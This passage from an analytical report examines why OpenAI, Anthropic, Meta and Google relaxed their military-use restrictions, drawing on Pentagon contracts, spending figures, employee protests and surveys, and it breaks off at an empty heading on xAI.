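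The blog post did refer vaguely to what others were doing. It said that "numerous organizations and governments" were developing AI for various fields, and listed national security between transportation and energy. Google may have meant its competitors' defence work, but it could equally have meant governments' own projects.

According to another Axios article on the Paris interview, Hassabis said that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development turns into a race, and that rules to control it work only when most nations agree to them. He was discussing safety and international regulation, not Google's military work. But someone who believes that restraint has to be shared will probably see less point in a pledge that other companies do not make.

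OpenAI's internal discussion is slightly better evidence than a press release, because the executives were speaking to employees who knew the company well and could challenge them. Still, the executives are not reported to have mentioned Anthropic's deal with Palantir or Meta's exception. They may have avoided the subject because keeping up with competitors would not have reassured staff who were already worried about working with a weapons maker. In its later principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI attributed its changing approach to AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment", and again did not mention its rivals.

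### Which reasons recur

The table includes any reason that a company or one of its executives gave, up to the end of 2025, for the change or the defence work that followed.

| Reason | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can put the models to good use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democracies need to lead in AI | Yes | Only in Amodei's separate writing | Yes | Yes |
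| Others will go ahead anyway | Yes, authoritarian states | No | Yes, foreign developers | Yes, many developers, including American rivals |
| China is a competitor, by name | No | Only in Amodei's separate interview | Yes | No |
| The rules needed to be clearer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Government work helps win other regulated customers | No | No | No | Yes |
| A rival loosened its military rules | No | No | No | No |

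All four companies appealed to government needs, and three of them appealed to democracy and to what others would do anyway. Only one company named China, only one said it was clarifying its rules, and only one mentioned winning other regulated customers. The reasons that several companies shared are the least informative, because executives could have given most of them in 2023. OpenAI's difficulty with the DARPA contest and Meta's need to defend open models are more informative. Both companies would have had these problems even if their rivals had kept their military rules unchanged. By contrast, the wide availability that Google's Hassabis described was partly the result of rivals' decisions.

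## Government demand, contracts and money

All four companies said governments could put their models to good use, and the Pentagon was the largest government customer they could win. If the Pentagon began seeking language models shortly before the companies loosened their rules, its demand could explain the changes even if the companies did not copy each other. This makes Pentagon demand the strongest candidate for a pressure that affected all four. It is also easier to study than most such pressures because the Pentagon has to disclose some of its purchases.

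### The Pentagon's interest in language models

The Pentagon was interested in language models before any of the companies changed its rules. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to look for uses of generative AI and assess the risks. The task force was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI programmes. By November, Hicks said, the department had found more than 180 tasks such tools could help with, including debugging software and assessing battle damage. She also said that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

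OpenAI dropped its ban two months after Hicks's remarks. That timing is consistent with a common pressure on AI developers, but Hicks was describing possible uses, not offering contracts. Someone at an AI company who read her remarks would have learned that a very large customer was interested but did not think the product was ready.

Much of the Pentagon's demand was for help with office work. Its staff have to follow a huge number of regulations, and Breaking Defense (2025) described language models as especially valuable for summarising them. The Army had also used generative AI to draft acquisition documents. OpenAI's and Meta's old rules could have blocked even this work, so the demand gave both companies a reason to change them. It gave Google much less reason to change its 2018 pledge, which had never ruled out such work.

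President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make AI easier to buy, including from companies without experienced contracting teams. A framework issued with it barred agencies from certain uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These government limits could make a company more comfortable relaxing its own, although a later president could withdraw them.

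On 11 December 2024 the CDAO replaced Task Force Lima with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, meant to get new models into use faster. The Pentagon set aside about $100 million for pilot projects and related work, in areas from command and control to healthcare records. GZERO Media presented OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced a week earlier, as a response to military demand. Military demand in general is a plausible influence, but the cell itself could have affected only Google's decision, because the other three companies had already loosened their restrictions when it opened.

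### What the spending figures measure

The stated size of a government contract may be either its ceiling, which is the most the agency may spend under it, or its obligation, which is the money the agency has legally committed. An agency may end up paying almost nothing under a contract with a very high ceiling.

Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), writing for the Brookings Institution in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Spending by the U.S. Government*, reported both. They compared federal AI contracts in the periods leading up to August 2022 and August 2023:

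| | To August 2022 | To August 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, potential value | $355 million | $4.56 billion | About 13 times |
| All agencies, obligations | $261 million | $675 million | About 2.6 times |
| Pentagon, potential value | $269 million | $4.32 billion | About 16 times |
| Pentagon, obligations | $190 million | $557 million | About 2.9 times |

The widely repeated figure of nearly 1,200% is the growth in potential value, which is what agencies would spend if they extended every contract to its full terms. Committed money grew much less, but still nearly tripled at the Pentagon.

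Fortune (2024) found slower growth over a longer period. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the Pentagon awarded roughly $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies. Both numbers were about 20% higher than for 2021 and 2022. The two analyses differ widely on how much demand grew, but they don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and probably count different contracts.

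Neither analysis separates language models from other kinds of AI. The Pentagon had been buying those other kinds since at least Project Maven, and the later Brookings period ended in the same month that Task Force Lima began. Most of the growth that Larson and colleagues measured therefore came before the Pentagon had any organised programme for the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. As late as November 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests. The average award over the two years had been about $2 million per company. The companies that loosened their rules in 2024 were mostly responding to what the Pentagon might buy later.

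### Four agreements with the same ceiling

In the summer of 2025 the CDAO signed four larger contracts, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for prototypes in both "warfighting and enterprise domains". It signed with OpenAI on 16 June, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, though most accounts date all four contracts to July. The other three followed on 14 July. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists them under Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be the company xAI used.

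All four were "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The CDAO (2025) said it was taking a "commercial-first approach" and wanted the companies to build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task. It added that staff could already use many commercial models through military platforms. One was the Maven Smart System, a descendant of the project that Google left after its employees protested.

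The CDAO seems to have planned its agreements with the four AI companies as a set, although the other three awards came four weeks after OpenAI's. The day after OpenAI's award, a CDAO official said more partnerships with frontier AI companies were on the way, DefenseScoop reported. The agreements also have consecutive reference numbers, from 0012 for OpenAI to 0015 for xAI, though the office may simply have signed no other agreements of this type in between. If so, the companies signed at about the same time because of the buyer's schedule, rather than because the others hurried to follow OpenAI. Convenience stores' schedules similarly bunched the launches of Japanese soft drinks.

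At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of the ceiling. OpenAI's total was still about $2 million when HigherGov's entry was last updated in March 2026. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI through other contracts that the entry does not cover.

This money cannot have directly caused the rule changes, because Google had removed its pledge four months before OpenAI signed. The earlier changes may instead have helped make these agreements possible, since a Pentagon office can plan contracts with four leading developers only if their rules allow the work. Anthropic described its award as "a new chapter" in its work for the government, which had begun with deployments more than a year earlier.

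### What the released contract papers show

The public learned more about the agreements in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring the case, and The Intercept described the documents in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

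The four agreements share much of their text. Under all of them, the Pentagon can brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and the companies give feedback on its AI strategy. All four companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and to forecast the risks of their future models. The shared text also mentions refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Google's papers include some duties specific to Google, such as leading seminars on responsible AI.

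The common wording almost certainly came from the Pentagon, since companies competing for the same customer do not normally see each other's contracts. The contracts are the clearest example of a single buyer making rival companies' commitments look alike. By contrast, the rules the companies wrote for themselves in 2024 differed a great deal.

However, the developers also agreed to advise the Pentagon, which complicates the idea that they faced a common pressure. One purpose of Google's agreement is to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", and the other companies took on similar duties. The Pentagon was paying its suppliers partly to help it decide what it should want from them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.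 They have a similar conflict when they advise the Pentagon on what it needs. If developers were already giving such advice informally in 2023 and 2024, they helped create the pressure they faced.

### How the agreements treated usage policies

The Intercept does not report any clause in the 2025 texts that overrode a company's usage policy or required compliance with it. Such a clause could be redacted. But OpenAI said when it announced its award that all uses had to comply with its policies, and Anthropic's later account suggests that the Pentagon had not yet objected to such policies.

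The Pentagon did not demand that Anthropic abandon its usage policy and accept "all lawful uses" until the fall of 2025, according to the company's court complaint, as Sriram summarised it for Reuters. By then Anthropic had already relaxed many of its standard restrictions for national security customers. PPC Land mentions a government-specific addendum to Anthropic's usage policy and special versions of Claude less likely to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations. The Pentagon thus seems to have been willing to sign the July agreement with Anthropic's remaining restrictions in place.

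The Pentagon also wanted models that refused less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found that one version of an amendment to OpenAI's agreement called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government had signed a document on 6 February 2026 agreeing to an amendment with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the refusal clause was final, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the clause came from a draft that "the Department" had proposed and OpenAI had rejected.

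Whichever version the parties signed, OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, so in this case the pressure to loosen safeguards came from the customer. But the request came a year after Google removed its pledge, and it does not establish that the Pentagon was making the same demand in 2024.

Outsiders still know very little about the contracts' terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Pentagon in July 2026 that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The Brennan Center points out that because many military AI systems are proprietary, even the Pentagon may not get the data it needs to monitor them.

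### Whether the money was large enough to matter

The table compares the ceiling and the initial obligation with the 2025 revenue of the three developers that had loosened their rules and signed agreements.

| Company | Revenue | $200 million ceiling | $2 million obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $403 billion | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | 1.5% | 0.015% |
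| Anthropic | Over $5 billion a year, at its August 2025 rate | Under 4% | Under 0.04% |

These percentages overstate the contracts' size, because they compare the full two-year ceiling with a single year's revenue. The Pentagon first committed $2 million, which Alphabet takes in about every three minutes. For Anthropic it was a few hours' revenue, and it was less than a top AI researcher could earn in a year. If loosening a rule had made one or two such researchers resign, replacing them could have cost more than that first commitment.

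Anthropic had the most to gain relative to its size but changed its written rules the least, while Google had the least to gain and removed its whole list of prohibited applications. Meta did not get one of the four agreements, and it earned nothing directly when agencies used Llama, which it gives away for free. If direct income had driven the changes, one would expect the companies with more to gain to have loosened their rules more.

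Later contracts could have mattered far more than the 2025 agreements. JEDI, the cloud contract that Google declined to bid for in 2018, was worth up to $10 billion. A one-in-ten chance of winning a contract that size would be worth $1 billion to a company, five times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. The Intercept found that amendments to the agreements added new deliverables, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies for its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year across nine AI firms that had recent CDAO awards or large stakes in companies that had them. That sum includes much more than language models, but it gives some idea of what an established supplier can earn.

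Defence work also gives a company access to problems and data it could not get elsewhere. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon could share test datasets for military tasks and briefings on military operations. That information could help a developer build a better product for the next competition and widen its lead over developers that stayed out.

The Pentagon can also affect a company's standing with other customers. Google's Demis Hassabis had said that government work helps win business from banks and healthcare providers. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued in court that a government ban could cost it billions in lost revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic had every reason to make the damage look large, but the loss it claimed was at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement,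 so most of it would have had to come from other business.

It is less clear that executives were thinking about such losses in 2024. No one had yet threatened an American AI developer with a supply-chain risk designation, and a company could refuse military work with little fear of punishment. Access and the hope of later contracts therefore explain the original changes better than fear of the Pentagon does.

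### Whether AI companies needed persuading

Many AI companies may have been willing to work with the Pentagon before developers loosened their restrictions. For his doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, maturity, location and experience of defence work, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. Bowne, a serving military lawyer, concluded that the AI industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite how it bought things. He counted contract law and procurement practice among the most significant obstacles.

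Bowne covered ethics as a separate subject in both the survey and the interviews. He asked how much the firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their own technology, and whether they feared that defence work would harm their image. One of his six recommendations was that the Pentagon develop an ethical framework with industry, universities and international partners. But his main argument was that better contracts would attract more firms, and he favoured the same flexible agreements that the CDAO used in 2025.

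Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before any of the four companies had loosened its rules. His findings suggest that OpenAI and Meta were unusual among AI firms in banning military work, and that other firms' willingness to do it did not depend on them. The findings call for some caution, because people who agree to discuss defence contracts with a military lawyer are probably friendlier to defence than those who decline. The average AI firm also had no well-known ban to justify dropping, nor thousands of employees who might protest. Easier contracts could have encouraged a small company to bid without affecting decisions at Google.

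### Srnicek's explanation

In *Silicon Empires* (2026), Nick Srnicek, who writes about the political economy of technology, argues that the most capable models are so expensive that their developers need patient funders. A defence ministry is an obvious one, since it has a large budget and doesn't need a quick profit. But Srnicek thinks the need for funding alone cannot explain how quickly and uniformly the companies changed their positions. He attributes that speed and uniformity to a change in the relationship between the state and technology firms.

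The figures support his doubts about money. In March 2025 OpenAI announced an investment of up to $40 billion, which is 200 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement and about 20,000 times what the Pentagon first obligated. Private investors and cloud companies were the funders willing to wait for returns in these years. The Pentagon could have become one later, but in 2024 it was mostly paying for tests.

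The companies changed quite different rules, so their changes were less uniform than Srnicek assumes. But each company became more willing to serve American defence or intelligence agencies. A closer relationship between the state and technology firms would explain that, as well as why Meta opened Llama to American allies in consultation with Washington.

His explanation is harder to test than one based on contracts, because almost any decision to work with the government would be consistent with it. A changed relationship with the government could include export controls, fear of China, lobbying, and executives' hopes of influence. The explanation is also compatible with imitation, since if companies came to see good relations with Washington as necessary, they would have watched closely which of their rivals was getting ahead there.

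### How one buyer makes rivals of its sellers

A shared buyer can make AI companies compete with each other as well as put common pressure on them to loosen their rules, and the form of its contracts affects how strong these effects are. Suppose the Pentagon divides 12 units equally among willing suppliers, and each company would lose 5 units by loosening its rules. One supplier would get 12, and two would get 6 each. A third would reduce everyone's share to 4, less than the 5 it would lose, so it would stay out. In this case, each company that loosens its rules makes the next one less likely to follow.

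If the Pentagon offers every company its own contract worth 6, all of them will agree whatever their rivals do. The separate contracts of 2025, each with a $200 million ceiling, were closer to this. But Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would still compete for task orders, the individual jobs that bring in the money.

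Suppose instead that the contract is worth only 4 units, while a company loses 5 by loosening its rules, so none has reason to do it. One company then agrees anyway, perhaps because its staff object less. The Pentagon now has a supplier and can do without the others, so each of them would lose 2 units in access and future work by refusing. They would lose only 1 by agreeing, since the contract offsets 4 of the 5, so they agree. They count as imitators because they would have kept their rules if their rival had.

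The third case is the most important for the events of 2024, but it has the least evidence. Confirming it would require a record of a Pentagon official telling one developer what another had accepted, or of a developer worrying about this. The Intercept reports no such record among the released papers, which begin only in 2025.

The Pentagon's demand explains why the companies all moved in the same direction and why their exceptions favoured American agencies. It does not explain the order in which they moved, since Hicks's task force was public from August 2023 and the companies acted five to eighteen months later. Differences between the companies could explain the order. For example, OpenAI's involvement in a DARPA contest was awkward, and Google had a difficult history with its staff.

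Government demand was not enough by itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that earlier government attempts to bring Silicon Valley into defence work had mixed results, and gives Project Maven as its example. In 2018 the Pentagon had far more money to offer Google than it offered in 2025, but Google still left Maven because its employees objected.

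## Employee resistance and accounts from inside the companies

In 2018, Google's employees pressured the company into giving up Project Maven. If staff at all four companies had lost that power by 2024, each company could have loosened its restrictions without copying the others. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said employees' leverage had never been "very direct" and had come from making controversial projects so much trouble that they were "not worth it".

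In the threshold model, employee resistance is part of the cost c to a company of loosening its restrictions. This cost falls if fewer employees object to military work, or if those who object can do less about it.

### Protest at Google in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested at least nine people, according to National Review. Google quickly fired 28 employees (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*) and about 20 more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organised the protest, put the total at about 50, which Google declined to confirm. On 18 April, Google's chief executive,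 Sundar Pichai, warned staff not to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work (Fortune, 2024).

The dismissals are hard to compare with 2018, when the Maven protesters signed a letter and some resigned. Google told Business Insider that everyone it fired over Nimbus had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, and many companies would fire people for occupying an office. But Google had already fired four activist software engineers in November 2019. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reports that they planned to accuse the company of illegal retaliation. Google's tolerance for protest therefore seems to have fallen years before OpenAI dropped its military ban.

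DeepMind's staff tried a quieter method. Nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, a copy of which TIME reviewed. They asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate claims that armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud;
- end military users' access to DeepMind's technology;
- create a body to keep such users out in future.

DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, responded at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

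The Maven letter had more than 4,000 signatures when Google's parent company employed roughly 85,000 people. That is about 5%, similar to the share of DeepMind's staff who signed the 2024 letter. DeepMind's staff were probably more opposed to military work than the rest of Google, so the similar shares do not show that opposition across the company stayed the same. But they suggest that a lack of support among DeepMind's staff was not why the 2024 letter failed.

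The DeepMind signatories argued that military work violated Google's AI Principles. Ibrahim's reply also closely followed the promises in that document. When Google deleted the weapons pledge from the principles eight months later, employees lost the text they had been using to hold the company to account.

### The response to Google's deleted pledge

Some employees responded to the deletion in February 2025 with jokes on Memegen, Google's internal message board. One showed Pichai searching Google for "how to become weapons contractor?", according to a Business Insider story republished by Kastle FM. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), Parul Koul, a Google engineer and union president, complained that the company had acted "without input from its employees".

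Efforts to unionise came later. Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025) reported in April, citing the Financial Times, that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had been trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They mainly wanted to challenge sales to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government, but they also objected to the deletion of the pledge, according to Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns*. In May 2026, 98% of the union's members at DeepMind backed a request for formal recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff. They wanted Google to restore the pledge and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise, and Nolan confirms that the union had not balloted DeepMind's staff as a whole.

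The reaction in February 2025 may have been muted partly because the deletion did not commit Google to any new project. The Maven protesters could demand that Google leave a particular contract, but the deletion gave employees no contract to refuse to work on.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had plenty of bargaining power when the company dropped its ban on military use. In November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. OpenAI removed the ban seven weeks later, so a loss of bargaining power cannot explain its policy change, the first among the four companies. Perhaps few employees objected, or few noticed, since OpenAI had not drawn attention to the new wording. They may also have cared much more about Altman and the value of their shares than about the usage policy.

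OpenAI's partnership with Anduril met more visible opposition. Employees asked on internal forums how OpenAI would stop Anduril from using the technology against crewed aircraft, according to The Decoder, which drew on messages seen by The Washington Post. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, while others supported the deal. Executives answered that the work was purely defensive. When they also cited the threat from authoritarian states, some employees pointed out that the United States arms authoritarian allies. The Decoder does not say how many employees objected and mentions no petition, resignation or concession by management.

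Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and the company often asked for her feedback on its military usage policies. She left in June 2025. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, which she published in February 2026, argues that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use. She wrote that their rules are vague and change often, which preserves "optionality" for their leaders. She expected the rules to change again under "a variety of invisible pressures", and told readers that they were one of those pressures.

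Shoker's main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-source models. OpenAI had told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with its usage policy. She points out that the policy can be read in several ways. A tool that turns speech into digital commands might count as part of the weapon, or as a separate product connected to it.

She also suggests that companies may call their work "non-offensive" to reduce criticism from employees and the public, as Google did with Maven. OpenAI's answer to its staff about Anduril fits that description. But she says executives may instead misunderstand how people and machines share decisions in war.

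Shoker worked at OpenAI when it dropped the ban, and she remembers the old rule as "a complete prohibition on military use". Her recollection is useful because OpenAI later said that the wording had been unclear. She says much less about why the company changed the rule. She describes the essay as her opinion and says she draws only on public reporting, so her remark about optionality is an informed interpretation of the policies, not a report of what executives said in private. She does not explain which pressures led to the January 2024 change or whether OpenAI's leaders discussed their rivals. She also writes about several companies but has direct experience of only one.

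If she is right about companies keeping their options open, the dates of policy changes are a poor guide to when they decided to do military work. A company with vague rules can follow a rival without changing them. OpenAI, for example, made its deal with Anduril without changing its published policy.

Most other insiders in these accounts are current employees who spoke anonymously. They are good sources for what happened, especially when reporters could check documents, as TIME did with the DeepMind letter and notes from the June meeting. They are less reliable on what most employees think, because unhappy staff have more reason to talk to reporters. They were also usually not present when executives decided to change a policy, so they can report only the reasons managers gave them.

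### Whether technology workers changed their minds

Surveys can reach employees who never sign a letter or speak to the press. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals about Pentagon work in 2019 and later compared its results with those of a survey by the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does a lot of defence research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a much larger group to name their main worry about AI. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) asked students in Canada and the United States about their job searches.

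| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019 | About 160 AI professionals at US companies | 38% positive about Pentagon-funded work, about 40% neutral, under 25% negative |
| RAND, 2021 | 1,178 software engineers | Most comfortable with many military uses of AI; 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers worldwide | Commonest worries: malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) |
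| Abdalla and colleagues, published 2026 | 90 final-year computer science students and recent graduates, from 129 respondents | 48% unconcerned about military use of their work; 30% concerned or strongly concerned |

The surveys do not show whether opinion changed between 2018 and 2025, because their questions and the groups surveyed differed. Response rates were also very low, at 1.4% for CSET and 1.1% for RAND. The surveys do suggest that outright opponents of military work were already a minority in 2019, a year after Maven. Google had given in to a minority in 2018, so later protests could have failed even if opposition had not shrunk.

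Opinion also depends heavily on the kind of work. CSET found that AI professionals were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses that included using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Such interception is close to what OpenAI and Anduril planned to do, so their partnership probably met less resistance than a project to build attack drones would have.

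The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides little evidence about resistance inside companies. Military use was not a separate category among the most common worries, although one answer classed as malicious use mentioned "armed forces". But someone who named misinformation as a worry might still refuse to build weapons, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

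Some opinions may have shifted at OpenAI. A current employee told reporters in 2026 that many colleagues recognised the need to support the government as the United States competes with China, according to KVIA. The employee also said that year's contract had felt rushed. This is one person's impression from more than a year after the Anduril deal. Bowne wrote in a 2023 thesis that there was little research beyond anecdotes on whether ethical concerns keep AI firms away from the Pentagon, and knew of only one other recent study of the question.

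Abdalla and colleagues also asked respondents how many people in their field shared a concern about military use. Respondents estimated 17%, but 30% of those surveyed shared it. Such an underestimate can prevent a protest. For example, someone who would sign a petition only if a quarter of their colleagues agreed would not sign if they believed the estimate, even though the true figure is high enough.

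### Layoffs, internal forums and politics

Google has made it harder for employees to find out what their colleagues think. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, told a reporter also named Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also blamed layoffs and companies' belief that AI might replace engineers.

The job market also seems to matter to people entering the industry. The students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among the considerations listed. One wrote that, given the economy, "I can't really restrict my scope". Some argued that someone else would take the job if they refused it, much as executives argue that another company would supply the customer.

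However, the weak job market did not put pressure on all four companies. Google and Meta cut thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast, and TIME noted in 2024 that leading machine-learning researchers were in high demand. Layoffs could have made an ordinary Google engineer afraid to protest, but they would have worried a senior OpenAI researcher much less. Few public accounts describe staff protests over military work at Meta or Anthropic in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether opposition there weakened or was ever strong.

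A change in political mood could have affected every company at once. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* plausibly links Google's crackdown on activism to a wider move among large corporations away from being "woke". The new administration may have made managers more confident, but it did not start the crackdown. Google fired the Nimbus protesters nine months before Trump returned to office, and the four engineers more than four years before that.

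### How rivals' moves could weaken protest

There is little evidence that managers cited rivals' military work in arguments with their own staff in 2024. Ibrahim's answer to DeepMind's staff was about Google's own rules, and OpenAI's executives talked about authoritarian states. A clear example comes from 2026, when employees questioned Altman about OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon. He warned that Elon Musk's xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. This is only weak evidence of what managers may have said earlier, because he was speaking more than a year after Google removed its pledge and was describing what a rival might do.

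Rivals' military work could also have weakened protest without any manager mentioning it, because a threat to resign is stronger when employees have somewhere better to go. Suppose 50 researchers strongly object to military work, and each would cost the company $4 million to replace. If a fifth of them would leave for a rival that refuses such work, loosening the rules costs the company $40 million. If every rival does military work and only one in 25 would leave, the cost falls to $8 million, even though the same 50 people object. The company has more freedom to loosen its rules because its rivals moved first, which makes this a form of imitation even if its executives never thought they were copying anyone.

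An industry-wide hiring freeze could produce the same fall from $40 million to $8 million, in which case the cause would be common pressure. Data on where objectors went after resigning, or why others stayed, could help distinguish these explanations, but companies do not normally publish it.

This kind of imitation is more plausible for Google than for the others. By February 2025, a Google researcher who wanted to avoid defence work could not do so just by moving to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. When Meta and Anthropic announced their deals in November 2024, their researchers could still have moved to Google, which still had its weapons pledge, though it was already selling cloud services to armed forces.

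## Firms that had no ban or were not rivals

Some companies sold technology to armed forces and had never banned military use. Others saw the same growing interest in defence but did not compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google. Comparing those four developers with both groups can help to show whether they were responding to common pressure or imitating each other, but the comparisons are messy, partly because some of the most suitable companies had invested in the developers.

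### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon had very few restrictions to loosen. In December 2022, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, the successor to JEDI, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google was therefore selling cloud services to the Pentagon two years before it removed its weapons pledge. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, called Amazon's cloud division perhaps the largest cloud provider to the Pentagon, with tens of billions of dollars in government contracts.

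Amazon was nevertheless one of the seven developers that Klyman found prohibiting weapons-related content in April 2024. A company can evidently keep such a rule and still do a lot of business with the military, perhaps because most of that business is ordinary computing, or because large customers negotiate their own terms. This makes it harder to argue that Google had to delete its pledge to win defence contracts. But Google could not set aside a public pledge as quietly as Amazon could waive its rule for a customer in a private contract.

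### OpenAI's models at the Pentagon before January 2024

Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to government customers on 7 June 2023, 217 days before OpenAI dropped its military ban. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023) announced that public agencies and their partners could use GPT-4 and GPT-3 through Azure Government, its public-sector cloud. The Defense Department was already an Azure Government customer. Its Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, planned to experiment with the models, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies*.

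At first the models stayed in Microsoft's commercial cloud, and agencies sent queries to them over its private network. Microsoft recommended that government customers apply to turn off data logging. If Microsoft approved, it stored none of their prompts or the models' answers, so any rule against military use would have been hard to enforce on those accounts.

By October 2023 Microsoft was suggesting uses much closer to combat. At a US Space Force training seminar in Los Angeles, a Microsoft employee presented a list of "common" government uses of OpenAI's tools. One was using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create images to train battle management systems, which commanders use to coordinate troops, artillery and air strikes. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed the slides the following April. Microsoft said this was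 only a potential use and it had not started the work. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and had not sold any tools to the Defense Department, although it had given its own presentation at the seminar.

Microsoft also told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI's ban therefore seems to have applied only when the Pentagon bought directly from OpenAI. While the ban was in force, Microsoft could still sell GPT-4 to the military, so OpenAI lost direct sales without keeping its technology from the armed forces. That gave OpenAI a reason to drop the ban regardless of what Anthropic, Meta and Google were doing.

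The Microsoft offer also makes it less clear when imitation could have begun. From June 2023, executives at the other three companies could read in the press that defence agencies had access to a competitor's best model. If any of them decided to follow OpenAI into military work, they may have been reacting to this news rather than to the policy change seven months later.

Microsoft and Amazon are poor comparison firms in one respect, because each could influence one of the four developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Amazon was Anthropic's. Hays noted that both could profit from adding AI models to what they already sold the Pentagon. They may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to allow defence work, or passed on their military customers' requests. By April 2025, Microsoft had authorisation to offer OpenAI's models at every US government classification level, two months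 before OpenAI signed its own $200 million agreement (Microsoft, 2025).

### xAI

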